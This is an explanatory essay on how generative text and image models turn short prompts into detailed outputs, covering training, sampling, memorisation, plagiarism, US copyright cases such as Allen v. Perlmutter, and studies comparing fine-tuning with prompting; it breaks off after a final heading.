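# Where generative models get their expressiveness: prompts, training data, memorisation and plagiarism

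## What does it mean to say that a generative model's expressiveness comes from its training data?

A generative model is a program trained on a very large collection of existing examples to produce text, pictures, music, video or computer code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use generative models for text, and Midjourney and Stable Diffusion use them for pictures. The user supplies a prompt, the text or image that tells the model what to produce, and usually gets back something far more detailed. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *Talkin’ ’Bout AI Generation*, a guide to the technology and the US copyright law around it, asked Midjourney for "a weasel on the first day of high school". The prompt doesn't specify the animal's clothes or expression, the lighting or the style of drawing, all of which a finished picture needs.

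A common answer is that the training data supply what the prompt leaves out. On this view, a model's expressive range, the variety of distinct and detailed outputs it can produce, comes mainly from the human work it was trained on. This is plausible but imprecise, because "comes from" can mean anything from "would not exist without" to "is a copy of".

### How the two kinds of model work

Both kinds of model are usually neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a number called a weight. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them a little at a time over a very large number of examples.

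A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Lee and colleagues follow one training sentence, "In the summer, I like to go to the beach". The training program shows the network "In" and has it predict the next token, "the". Then it shows "In the", for which the right answer is "summer", and so on to the end of the sentence. After a wrong or low-confidence prediction, the program adjusts the network's weights to make the right token more probable. "Beach" ends up more probable than "slopes" after that opening because writers use "summer" with "beach" more often than with "slopes", not because anyone gave the network a rule about holidays.

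When someone uses the finished model, the network reads the prompt and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure then picks one of them. This is sampling: a random draw that favours the probable tokens. The program adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, over and over. The probability of a whole output is therefore a product of many small steps:

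p(x₁, x₂, …, xₖ | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(xₖ | prompt, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

How likely a model is to pick an improbable word depends on a setting called the temperature. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, imagine a model that has seen many fairy tales and gives "time" a probability of 0.95 after "once upon a". If its training data also include Poe's "The Raven", some of the remaining probability goes to "midnight". Suppose for simplicity that "midnight" gets all of the remaining 0.05. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With the same weights and prompt, the probability of "midnight" rises to about 0.19 at T = 2 and falls to about 0.003 at T = 0.5.

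A diffusion model, the usual kind for images, learns from pictures with captions. During training, a program adds random noise to a picture in small steps until it looks like television static. The network then tries to remove the noise, again in small steps, and the program adjusts the network's weights according to how closely the result matches the original. To generate a new picture, the system starts from pure static, treats the prompt as the caption, and applies the network repeatedly, removing some noise each time. Different static leads to a different picture, so image services can offer four versions of one request.

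In both kinds of model, the randomness comes from a random seed, which is an arbitrary starting number. With the same seed, prompt and settings, the model gives the same output, apart from differences caused by hardware.

### What can shape an output

To a user, as Lee and colleagues put it, an output depends on the choice of system, the prompt and chance. Most of the interesting causes sit inside the choice of system. Taking it apart gives a longer list:

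- The prompt. "A big dog" settles very little. A prompt can also ask for the dog to face left in a spacesuit on the moon, in oils, after Cézanne. Modern language models accept prompts of hundreds of pages, so a user can paste in a whole book and the output may depend on every word of it.
- The training data. Sewon Min and colleagues trained a language model only on public-domain and permissively licensed text, and it did worse on subjects that such text covers thinly. Aaron Gokaslan and colleagues also saw quality drop when they trained image generators only on Creative Commons pictures.
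- The network's design and the training procedure: how many layers, how they connect, which algorithm adjusts the weights and for how long. Even a different random seed during training produces a different model from the same data.
- Fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of data. The chatbot Vicuna, for example, is Meta's Llama model after extra training on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared.
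- Feedback. People rate outputs, and the developer trains the model further towards the ones they prefer.
- Sampling, including the temperature.
- Whatever the service adds or removes while the model runs. Many services put hidden instructions in front of the user's prompt, and a model with orders to act as a translator behaves unlike one with orders to act as a poet. Some insert search results. Filters can refuse a request, or withhold an output that looks too much like a training example.

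Several of these overlap with "training data", and the claim can sound more or less true depending on how broadly that term is defined. In most arguments it means the books, web pages and pictures that people made for their own purposes. But ratings and fine-tuning examples are data too, and ChatGPT wrote some of the data used to train Vicuna. The claim is easier to defend if all of this counts as training data than if only novels and photographs do, but defending the broader claim does less to show what the model owes to novelists and photographers.

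### Three claims that people run together

A prompt can leave most of an output's details open without those details coming from the training data, and the details can come from the training data without the output being a copy. People arguing about generative models often treat these three claims as one.

Cooper and Grimmelmann explain randomness with a small program that receives the words "apple banana" and decides by coin toss whether to capitalise each letter. The eleven letters allow 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible outputs. The input doesn't determine which letters are capitalised, and the program has no training data, so the pattern of capitals comes from chance. Every generative model also uses chance, so a detailed output from a prompt with little detail does not by itself show that the detail came from training.

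A diffusion network with its initial random weights would not turn noise into a recognisable animal, which is a good reason to think training matters a great deal. This argument is different from the one about short prompts, and it leaves open how much of the result to credit to the data and how much to the design of the network that learned from them.

An output can also get its details from the training data without being a copy. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare two pictures. The first came from a user who asked OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 for Darth Vader getting into a bike accident in Telford, an English town. The helmet and the bicycle plainly owe something to training images, but the film character never had such an accident and no training picture shows one. The second came from researchers who gave Stable Diffusion the name "Ann Graham Lotz" and got back a near-exact copy of one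 photograph of her from its training data, slightly grainier and slightly shifted.

The Vader picture may copy something even if it is not a copy of any training image. Researchers normally compare whole images, so they would miss a helmet that closely matches one in a film still. Vader is also a recognisable character, which may matter to copyright law even when no single image matches.

A model can also copy text from its prompt that was not in its training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann told ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and it did. Then they gave it a parody they had just made up, about spice and the recipes of the Starlight Diner, and it repeated that equally well by copying the prompt. To show that text came from the weights, an experimenter has to get the model to produce something the prompt did not contain.

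The word "pattern" makes it easier to confuse learning from texts with copying them. A pattern can be as general as the fact that every frame of one video format is 3,840 pixels wide, or as specific as the fact that "regarded" follows "widely" in the first sentence of a certain Douglas Adams novel. A model that has learned enough patterns of the specific kind has memorised the whole novel. AI companies often say that their models learn patterns and not texts, which sounds like a denial of copying but doesn't rule it out.

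### Memorisation, extraction, regurgitation, plagiarism and infringement

Cooper and Grimmelmann, a computer scientist and a law professor, wrote their definition of memorisation for lawyers. They say a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that specific piece. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026) still relies on the same wording.

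In this definition, "reconstruct" covers any method, including ones nobody has found yet. "Substantial portion" excludes stock phrases. "That specific piece" excludes general knowledge that a model has learned from thousands of sources, as well as anything that was never in the training data. A model that had seen no picture of Elsa from *Frozen* might still produce a good likeness of her, but that would not be memorisation. Cooper and Grimmelmann deliberately set no threshold for "near-exact", because similarity between photographs and similarity between paragraphs need different measures.

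Memorisation, on this account, is a state of the weights that arises during training. Regurgitation happens when the model outputs memorised material, whether or not the user wanted it. It is called extraction when the user causes it on purpose. A model can memorise material without either happening. Google Books offers an analogy. Google scanned complete books, but it shows searchers only snippets and permanently withholds one page in ten. If the scans were a model, it would have memorised the withheld pages without ever regurgitating them.

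Extracting a long, distinctive passage from a model shows that the model memorised it, because the odds of producing it by luck are negligible. Repeated failures to extract a passage are much weaker evidence that the model didn't memorise it, since an untried method might work. We can rule out memorisation only if the passage was definitely absent from the training data.

Copyright infringement is, broadly, the legal wrong of copying someone's protected expression without permission and without a defence such as fair use, the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying. Copyright protects how an author expresses something, but not facts or ideas. Length is a poor guide to whether a phrase is protected. One American court held that the words "E.T. Phone Home!!" on a mug were enough to infringe the copyright in the film, while another refused protection to the longer phrase "most personal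 sort of deodorant".

Plagiarism is the use of another person's words, images or ideas without credit, whether or not it is illegal. A student who hands in pages of Virginia Woolf's *To the Lighthouse* as original work plagiarises but does not infringe copyright, at least in the United States, where the novel is in the public domain. Someone who posts a recent bestseller online under its author's name, without permission, infringes copyright but does not plagiarise. A model can also regurgitate training data without plagiarism or copyright infringement. For example, ChatGPT has output the alphabetical list of the fifty US states, which nobody owns or needs to credit.

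Plagiarism also covers more than memorisation. Sarkar (2023), in *Exploring Perspectives on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Creativity of Knowledge Work*, notes that a model may repeat an idea from its training data in new wording, and that this can still be plagiarism if the idea was the valuable part, though a search for matching text would not find it. It is also not settled who the plagiarist would be. In January 2023, several academic publishers banned ChatGPT as a named author and treated scientists who used its text as plagiarising from ChatGPT, even if they listed it as a co-author.

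### Remix or new work

Sarkar reviews a debate that draws on these distinctions. Critics point to the vast quantity of human work in the training data and regard the output as randomised plagiarism, remix or collage. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and their co-authors gave these critics their slogan, "stochastic parrots". Blackwell, another critic Sarkar discusses, argues that a model has no beliefs or goals, so even a surprising output is a replay of human behaviour, and any creativity belongs to the person who makes something of it. More recently the journalist Alex Reisner wrote in *The Atlantic* that language models "don't 'learn'—they copy", and described training as compression, a comparison Ted Chiang made famous by calling ChatGPT a blurry JPEG of the web.

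Others call the outputs new work. In *The Fallacy of Compression*, Sag replies to Reisner that "compression" is accurate as computer scientists use the word but badly misleading to anyone who thinks of MP3s and Zip files. Sag says training produces compact internal representations of whatever patterns make predictions more accurate. Anthropic has told a court much the same about Claude in its defence against music publishers.

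The two sides disagree partly about facts, such as how often outputs match their sources, and partly about what originality means, which more measurements would not settle. Sarkar cites older views of creativity that do not depend on the content of the object, and does not try to refute the critics. In 1917, Marcel Duchamp signed a factory-made urinal without altering its shape, and changed the course of modern art. Roland Barthes held that every text is a "tissue of quotations". Jazz players quote one another's melodies in their solos, and listeners who recognise the tune hear a tribute.

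Communities decide for themselves what borrowing is acceptable, and not always as an outsider would expect. The Japanese manga world has long accepted fan art that openly reuses other people's characters. But in October 2022, people began posting AI-generated pictures in the styles of well-known manga artists, and some received death threats for it.

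## How much of an output does the prompt decide?

A short prompt leaves most of a long output open. In *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art*, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2024) argues that art results from making many choices. He estimates that a 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices, because a fiction writer chooses almost every word, consciously or not. A 100-word prompt takes about 100. If a model turns that prompt into the whole story, the user has made about 1% of the choices, and the model has to fill in for the rest.

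Chiang thinks a model can fill in the choices a prompt leaves open in two ways. It can average the choices other writers have made, which is bland, or imitate one particular writer, which is derivative. He reasons the same way about pictures. If someone asks for a knight in armour fighting a dragon, the image generator has to borrow most of the remaining choices from similar paintings online. The picture may be exquisite, but the user can't take credit for that. Chiang also doesn't think the choices left to the model are trivial. He doubts that a good thriller would be as entertaining if someone replaced every sentence with another of the same meaning.

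He expanded the argument in a talk at Princeton in March 2025. In the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), an interview about the talk, he says that a film-maker's budget limits what they can make, whereas a writer can do much the same work with a pencil as with a word processor. He can't picture a technology that gives anyone greater control over sentences, which are a writer's medium.

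The journalist Matteo Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, objected to defining art by the number of decisions behind it. One Dada artist made a famous collage by dropping strips of paper and pasting them where they fell. Salvador Dalí fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones, and Vera Molnar used simple algorithms to place lines and shapes. If a work needs a great many decisions to count as art, all of these would be hard to include, and perhaps so would Impressionist paintings, which critics complained took too little effort.

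This is a good objection to the definition, but it doesn't change the count. Whoever dropped the strips chose the paper and the procedure, but gravity determined where each strip landed. We can call the collage art even though the artist didn't choose the positions. Similarly, a person might make art with a short prompt even though nearly all the detail came from elsewhere.

In *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, Henry Oliver (2024) points out that a model makes very different choices under different prompts, and that a user can look at the result and prompt again. People have also devised prompting methods that produce more varied outputs. Oliver regards the technology as a new medium, though he concedes that AI wasn't yet writing good poetry. His point about different prompts suggests that a prompt may influence the output more than its word count implies, but measuring how much more requires a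 better unit than the word.

### Details that no particular artist supplied

In *Skater Beagle and the Puzzle of AI Creativity*, Sag argues that when the user doesn't supply the details of an image, it doesn't follow that particular artists in the training data did. As an example, Sag told Claude to write a prompt for an arresting image of a beagle on a skateboard, then gave that prompt to Google's Gemini. The result shows a joyful dog, ears flying, racing down a steep street at sunset with a city skyline behind. Sag had decided only that the image should be arresting and show a beagle on a skateboard.

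According to Sag, the rest came from a "latent space" implied by the training data, which is roughly the range of outputs a model can reach after training, including those nobody has made. Sag explains it with a chart of five points that rise from left to right. A straight line fitted to the points reaches a height of 6 at 6 units along, although none of the points lies there. That position depends on the line as well as the points, because a curve fitted to the same five points reaches a height of 6 at 4 units along.

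So the data imply a result only together with a choice of model, and a different choice gives a different result from the same data. Sag makes this point about the differences between language models, and it matters for any claim that expressiveness comes "from the training data". On the beagle, Sag grants that it is fair in some ways to credit the collective efforts of everyone whose work was in the training data. But the picture isn't a remix or a collage of their works, and Sag doesn't think it belongs to them. (Whether the developers' use of those works was fair use is a separate matter.)

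Sag and Chiang agree that most of the detail comes from outside the prompt. They disagree about whether the model borrows it from similar pictures or works it out from the whole collection, and neither offers a measurement. Sag's chart can't settle this. A straight line has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't store five points, but a curve with five can pass exactly through all of them. Neural networks have millions or billions of adjustable numbers, so a model can have a latent space of the kind Sag describes and still reproduce a training example at some places in it.

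### Measuring the prompt's share in bits

Chiang counts every word as one choice, which he admits is an oversimplification. Hardly any writer makes a real choice after "once upon a", for example. Information theory offers a finer unit, the bit, and a word carries more bits the less predictable it is. In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) used bits to score how much of a text a person contributed.

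The score starts from self-information, which is how surprising an output is to a model: minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability. An output with a probability of one in eight carries 3 bits, and halving the probability adds another bit. Since token probabilities multiply, the bits simply add up along the text. Write x for the prompt and y for the output. I(y) is the surprise of the text when the model has no prompt, and I(y|x) is the surprise that remains once the model has the prompt. Then:

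human contribution = (I(y) − I(y|x)) / I(y)

The score is close to 1 if the prompt makes the text almost certain, and 0 if the text is equally likely with or without the prompt.

To test the score, Xie and colleagues generated texts from varying amounts of human input. They took 2,000 items from each of four kinds of writing (paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems) and reduced each item to a summary, a title and, except for poems, a subject. The news articles average 533 words, their summaries 78, their titles 9 and their subjects 4. They then asked six language models either to polish the full text or to write a new one from only the summary, the title or the subject, five times for each input.

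The score fell at each step from polishing a text to writing one from only a subject. Telling the models to write news in a formal, informal, vivid or objective style made little difference to it. Calculating the score needs a model's probabilities, which services like ChatGPT don't release, so the scores for those services' outputs used the probabilities of an open model, such as Llama-3, instead. These scores also fell as human input decreased.

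The researchers also drew 1,500 pairs of Llama-3 outputs and had three people judge which output in each pair contained more human contribution. The judgments matched the score in 95.93% of the pairs. However, the researchers had included only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, and most of the disagreements came from pairs that differed by less than 0.2. Some differences are obvious without a score, such as that between a polished article and one written from a four-word subject. The test supports the score's ordering of clear cases, but it doesn't show whether a score of 0.4 means that a person contributed 40% of the output.

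Xie and colleagues scored real ChatGPT conversations, 2,000 with requests for help with creative writing and 500 with requests to edit or rewrite something. Editing generally scored higher. Of the two cases they describe in detail, an editing request scored 92.86% and a creative-writing request 16.14%.

The second figure is 16%, and the remaining 84% is the surprise left after the prompt, which random sampling settled. That 84% can't be read as the training data's share, because both I(y) and I(y|x) are calculated with the probabilities of a model that has already been trained. Both numbers therefore include whatever training did to make the text likely, and the published measure never isolates that effect.

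### An illustration with invented numbers

To measure the weights' share, we need to compare the trained model with an untrained one. Suppose a text has 250 tokens and the vocabulary has 2¹⁷, or 131,072, tokens. An untrained model gives every token the same probability, so each token takes 17 bits to encode and the text takes 250 × 17 = 4,250 bits. Suppose the trained model takes 1,000 bits for the same text without a prompt, or 4 bits a token, and 840 bits with the prompt.

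| What narrowed down the text | Calculation | Bits | Share of 4,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | 4,250 − 1,000 | 3,250 | 76% |
| The prompt | 1,000 − 840 | 160 | 4% |
| Random sampling | what remains | 840 | 20% |

On these numbers, Xie and colleagues' score would be 160/1,000, or 16%, about the same as in their creative-writing case. The prompt's share of the whole is much smaller, and the weights account for 76%. In a sense this supports the view that most of an output comes from training, but the 76% is less certain than it looks.

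Most of those 3,250 bits come from the weights merely making the text spell words and form sentences, which a random string of tokens wouldn't do. The total also depends on the untrained model it is measured against. If the developers doubled the vocabulary by adding 131,072 tokens that no text ever uses, an untrained model would need one more bit per token to encode the text, and the table would show another 250 bits for the weights for the same text. The weights also depend on the network's design and the training procedure, not only on the training data.

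The three rows also depend on one another. The prompt contributes its 160 bits only because of training, since an untrained network wouldn't connect the word "beagle" with anything. Sampling depends on training too, because it mostly picks from the many sensible sentences that the weights have made likely.

A few bits can also matter a great deal. Suppose a model with no prompt would write in French one time in 32. The instruction "in French" is then worth 5 bits, because after the first few words the model would have continued in French anyway, yet the instruction affects every word of the story. A high bit count may also have nothing to do with the user's imagination. A person who pastes in someone else's essay and asks for lighter punctuation will get a high human contribution score, since the score is calculated from the whole input, regardless of who wrote it.

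The formula gives its oddest result for memorised text. Suppose a user asks for the opening paragraph of a novel that the model has memorised. The model would rarely begin there without a prompt, so the paragraph might carry 30 bits, nearly all of them in the first few words. Given the request, the model is almost certain of every word, and perhaps 1 bit remains. The formula then gives a human contribution of 29/30, or 97%, even though the novelist wrote the paragraph and the user only named it.

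Xie and colleagues say that informational contribution should not be equated with creativity or originality, and they urge caution about using the score in copyright cases.

### What 624 prompts can add

Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* is a good test of how far repeated prompting can make up for the limits of a single prompt. Allen made the picture with Midjourney in 2022, won a state art competition with it and tried to register the copyright. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in the lawsuit that followed, he entered prompts at least 624 times, describing things such as the type of scene, tone, colours, composition and style or era. He had Midjourney make variations, settled on one image, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software.

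A given picture is at most n times as likely to appear among n pictures as in a single draw. Picking a favourite from the n can therefore make any result at most n times as likely, so it contributes at most log₂ n bits, however the user chooses. For 624 pictures that is about 9.3 bits. Midjourney produced images in sets, so Allen had more than 624 to look at. If every prompt produced four, he had 2,496, and the limit rises to 11.3 bits. Each further bit requires doubling the number of pictures.

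Rewriting the prompt is far more efficient than choosing among outputs. One word, chosen from 624 equally plausible words, can carry as much information as the choice among 624 finished pictures, and a prompt has room for many words. The brief stresses that there is no sign that Allen's first 623 prompts influenced how Midjourney processed the last one. That may be true, but Allen presumably learned from the failures, and what he learned could have affected the picture through the wording of later prompts, his choice among the results and his retouching.

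Chiang discusses a more extreme case. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL·E 2 to arrive at 20 for an exhibition at the Gagosian gallery. Choosing 20 images from 100,000 provides at most about 271 bits of information, or under 14 per image. Most of Miller's influence on the pictures probably came from writing detailed prompts and having the program repeatedly revise and manipulate the images. Chiang compares this process to hacking Microsoft Paint so that it behaves like Photoshop. Miller has said that later releases of DALL·E didn't give comparable results.

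### Prompts and legal control

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) considers the gap between prompt and output as a legal question. It asks whether a person controlled the expressive elements of the output, rather than how many bits they supplied. The Office concluded that, with the technology then generally available, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors. It regards prompts as instructions that convey only unprotected ideas.

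To show what it meant, the Office asked Gemini for a cat in spectacles and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe in stormy weather, plus a string of photographic terms. The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" the prompt also requested. The prompt didn't specify the cat's breed, colouring, pose or expression, so Gemini filled these in. It also gave the cat a human hand to hold the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

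The gaps the model filled are stronger evidence than the second cat, because a user could fix the random seed and get nearly the same cat every time without deciding anything more about it. The Office itself concludes that the degree of control matters, not whether the outcome is predictable.

The Office's legal reasoning rests on older cases about people who told others what to make. In one, a non-profit organisation commissioned a sculpture and gave the sculptor detailed suggestions, and an appeals court held that this didn't make the organisation an author. In another, a man had a printer rescale and relabel a collection of maps under his close direction, and the court held that he was the author because the printer had only carried out his instructions mechanically. The Office thinks today's generators are much more like the sculptor, but says this could change if users gain so much control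 that the system's part becomes mechanical.

The Copyright Office compares repeatedly revising a prompt to "re-rolling" the dice. Copyright doesn't reward effort as such, and accepting one of the results isn't the same as making it. In an analogy that law professor Daniel Gervais gave the Office, someone who wants a painting of an elephant at sunset and finds exactly that in a gallery is not its author. The dice comparison fits a user who keeps submitting the same words better than one who sees what is wrong and changes the wording, because a new prompt can make likely some pictures that were very unlikely before.

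In their comments to the Office, Sag, Pamela Samuelson and Christopher Jon Sprigman drew the line elsewhere. They argued that a person should count as the author of an output if their instructions are detailed enough for it to reflect their own conception. The "skater beagle" falls short of that. Sag also thinks that repeated, interactive work with a generator will often be authorship, so long as the user does more than pick a favourite output.

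The courts have settled only the easy case, in which the applicant claims no human direction. Stephen Thaler applied to register an image called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and named a machine as its sole author. According to Reed Smith's *DOJ Files SCOTUS Brief Opposing Thaler’s Bid to Overturn Human-Only Creation* (2026), he stated in his application that the machine had made it autonomously. In March 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026. IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) notes that the appeals court expressly left open how much human direction is enough when a person uses AI as a tool.

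*Allen v. Perlmutter*, which Allen filed in Colorado in September 2024, does raise that question. The U.S. Copyright Office had offered to register his own retouching if he disclaimed the image Midjourney produced, and he declined. According to the Office, outside forces, chiefly Midjourney's training data and the random noise it starts from, determined most of that image's expressive elements. This is a version of the claim that expressiveness comes from training data, made by one government agency about one picture.

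Allen replied in a motion that nobody had accused him of copying another work, and that a picture which won a competition could hardly be "garden variety", according to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025). The Office answered that it had never called the picture uncreative and was disputing who had created it. Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) still listed the case as pending on May 28, 2026, and there seems to have been no ruling since. Any ruling may soon be out of date, because the Office says in its brief that the dispute doesn't concern newer models, released from early 2025, that let a user edit an image step by step in plain English.

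### Cameras, long prompts and the user's own work

Allen also compares Midjourney to a camera. As IP & Media Law Updates summarises the argument, photographers get copyright even when the camera does something unexpected or luck plays a part, so the Office holds AI users to a standard it applies to nobody else. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld copyright in a photograph against the objection that a machine had made it. The photographer had posed the sitter, chosen the costume and draperies, and arranged the light.

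The comparison weakens the simplest version of Chiang's argument. A photographer of a forest doesn't choose where any leaf goes, so the photographer's choices must account for only a tiny part of the detail. If that disqualified someone as an artist, it would disqualify nearly all landscape photographers. Chiang answers that cameras turned out to offer a vast number of choices, which is why a professional's pictures look different from an amateur's, and he doesn't think a text box of a few hundred words can offer as many. Wong disagrees and compares AI to the camera, radio, television and the Jacquard loom, which wove complex textiles from punched cards and put weavers out of work but also made art possible.

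Sag explains the difference better. Going from a scene to a photograph is a small jump, which the photographer makes by choosing the framing and the moment. The photographer gets only a thin copyright, which covers that particular picture and not the forest. Going from a line of text to a finished image is a much bigger jump, and the model makes it. Another difference matters more for credit. The detail in a photograph of the forest comes from the forest itself, while the detail in a Midjourney image comes largely from training on pictures that people made.

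Chiang's argument is about short prompts. He accepts that if an image generator let someone control a picture very finely by entering tens of thousands of words over many sessions, that person could deserve to be called an artist. For novels, he imagines a program that takes 100,000 words of prompts and returns a different 100,000 words, and he allows that its user might deserve to be called the author. But he doubts that companies want to build such programs, because they sell ones that generate far more than the user puts in.

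People already use ordinary chatbots in a similar way. When Xie and colleagues sampled ChatGPT conversations, they based the size of each sample on how common that kind of request was in the collection, and had one request to edit or rewrite for every four for creative writing. A person who pastes in a draft and asks for corrections supplies most of the words, which is why the editing case scored 92.86%. Wong also thinks there are other options besides asking for a finished work and labouring over a blank page. For example, a writer might have a model play a character, and a painter might use one to try out colour schemes.

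Image generators can also work from a picture the user made. Kris Kashtanova drew a mask-like face with roses growing out of it and gave the drawing to an image generator with a short prompt for a photorealistic cyborg woman. The output kept the outline of the mask, the position of the nose and mouth, and the arrangement of the stems and leaves, and the generator added depth, skin and shadow. The U.S. Copyright Office registered the picture, *Rose Enigma*, but only for the human drawing that remained visible in it. It is unusually easy here to separate the user's contribution from the model's, because we can compare the drawing with the result.

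In Ankit Sahni's case, it is harder to separate what the prompt decided from what came from elsewhere. Sahni photographed a sunset over a building and instructed an AI program to render it in the style of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. The Office refused registration because it found that Sahni had too little control over the result and that the photograph didn't show through clearly enough. He sued in May 2026. Much of the composition presumably comes from the photograph, and much of the brushwork from Van Gogh, whose painting the program had been trained on. Sahni chose the style with only a few words.

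## Does new training data widen a model's range more than better prompting does?

If a model handles a style badly, the user can write a better prompt, perhaps with examples, or someone can fine-tune the model on more work in that style. Few experiments change one while holding the other constant, and those that come close measure different things. Some measure how well a model imitates a particular author, painter or face, and in these, fine-tuning has clearly outperformed prompting. Others measure how much a model's answers vary. Some prompts recover a good deal of variety, and new training data can either increase or reduce it.

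### Imitating an author

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared new training data with better prompting for literary prose in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They hired 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang, in excerpts of up to 450 words. The writers worked from 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of the new excerpt's content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

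The researchers also bought the works of 30 of these authors, all living, and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o wrote a summary of each passage. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the passages. Each author's training data excluded the passage that the test would ask for.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers judged pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The table shows the odds ratio for choosing the AI excerpt, with the approximate share of choices it received in brackets.

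| Readers | Question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained writers | Better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers | Better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The prompted column averages three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned column covers one model and 30 authors, and GPT-4o corrected grammar and awkward wording in the fine-tuned excerpts. I doubt these differences explain the gap, because fine-tuning raised the AI's share of the style judgments for 29 of the 30 authors, with a median gain of 34 percentage points.

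It is less clear what the new data added. The researchers had two books by Tony Tulathimutte and 22 by Haruki Murakami, but the amount of text per author didn't predict the gain. GPT-4o had probably already learned something about most of these authors. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, and the trained writers tended to reject prompted excerpts with high Pangram scores. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that penalty before fine-tuning and almost none afterwards. So fine-tuning may have worked partly by removing a chatbot's habits. Fine-tuning the model on a different good novelist could test this, since gains from losing those habits should partly remain.

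The experiment doesn't measure range directly either. Each fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o imitates one author, and the researchers didn't test whether it had become worse at imitating the other 49. Fine-tuning did widen what a person can get from GPT-4o, at a median cost of $81 per author.

The prompted models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz from March 2026 in which more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages and 54% preferred the AI's. That is close to the 57% of general readers who thought the prompted excerpts were better written, but the quiz is weak evidence of what trained writers would choose.

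### Could the gain come from recalled text?

Readers judged style with the author's original passage in front of them, so a model that had memorised that passage would have had an unfair advantage. The researchers measured each excerpt's overlap with the original using ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. Excerpts from the fine-tuned models scored between 0.16 and 0.23. In the rare cases where a model reproduced snippets verbatim, the researchers generated a new excerpt. They also found little verbatim text when they compared the excerpts with each author's complete works.

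These checks make it unlikely that readers were choosing copied passages. But because the researchers replaced any output that contained copied snippets, the experiment doesn't show how often such models regurgitate their training text. ROUGE-L would also miss a borrowed image or plot turn that had been reworded, the kind of reuse Sarkar describes. And GPT-4o's original training data, which OpenAI has not published, may have included the held-back passages. A later paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, has started a dispute over how readily fine-tuning makes a model reproduce books it has memorised.

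### How many pictures does an imitation take?

Researchers can count Stable Diffusion's training examples because its training pictures come from LAION, a public list of captioned images on the web. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) uses LAION to estimate an "imitation threshold", the number of training pictures of a person or art style at which a model starts to produce recognisable imitations. This differs from memorisation because the model doesn't have to reproduce any particular training picture.

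Verma and colleagues compared names that already had different numbers of pictures in the training data. The more direct method, removing one artist from the data, adding the pictures back in steps and training a new model each time, would by their estimate cost about $10 million for an artist with 100,000 pictures. They chose 400 names in each of four groups (celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists), some with hardly any training pictures and some with a great many. For each name they generated 1,000 pictures from five prompts and used a face-recognition or style-recognition network to compare them with the training pictures. An algorithm then looked for the number of training pictures at which the similarity jumped.

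For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, the threshold was 112 pictures for classical artists, 198 for modern artists, 234 for politicians and 364 for celebrities. For version 2.1, the four thresholds ranged from 185 to 527. The researchers suspect that version 2.1 needs more pictures because it processes prompts with a different text component, in which case the threshold would depend on the model's design as well as its data. Fifteen people's ratings of celebrity pictures agreed with the estimated threshold 82.5% of the time, and an art expert's judgments of 20 styles agreed 95% of the time.

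Similarity between the generated face and the celebrity's real face was near 0 for people with few training pictures and reached 0.5 for those with the most. It varied very little among the five prompts, which is good evidence that rewording a request won't produce a face the model hasn't learned. However, all five prompts only named the person and asked for a close-up. The researchers didn't try a long description of the face or a photograph as part of the prompt.

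Comparing different people, instead of one person with different amounts of data, can also mislead. Thandiwe Newton seemed to be an exception, because the model imitated her well although LAION had only 172 pictures of her under that name. Another 12,177 were under "Thandie". LAION had 706 pictures of Cacee Cobb, but the model imitated her badly, probably because only six showed her alone.

### A painter trained on photographs

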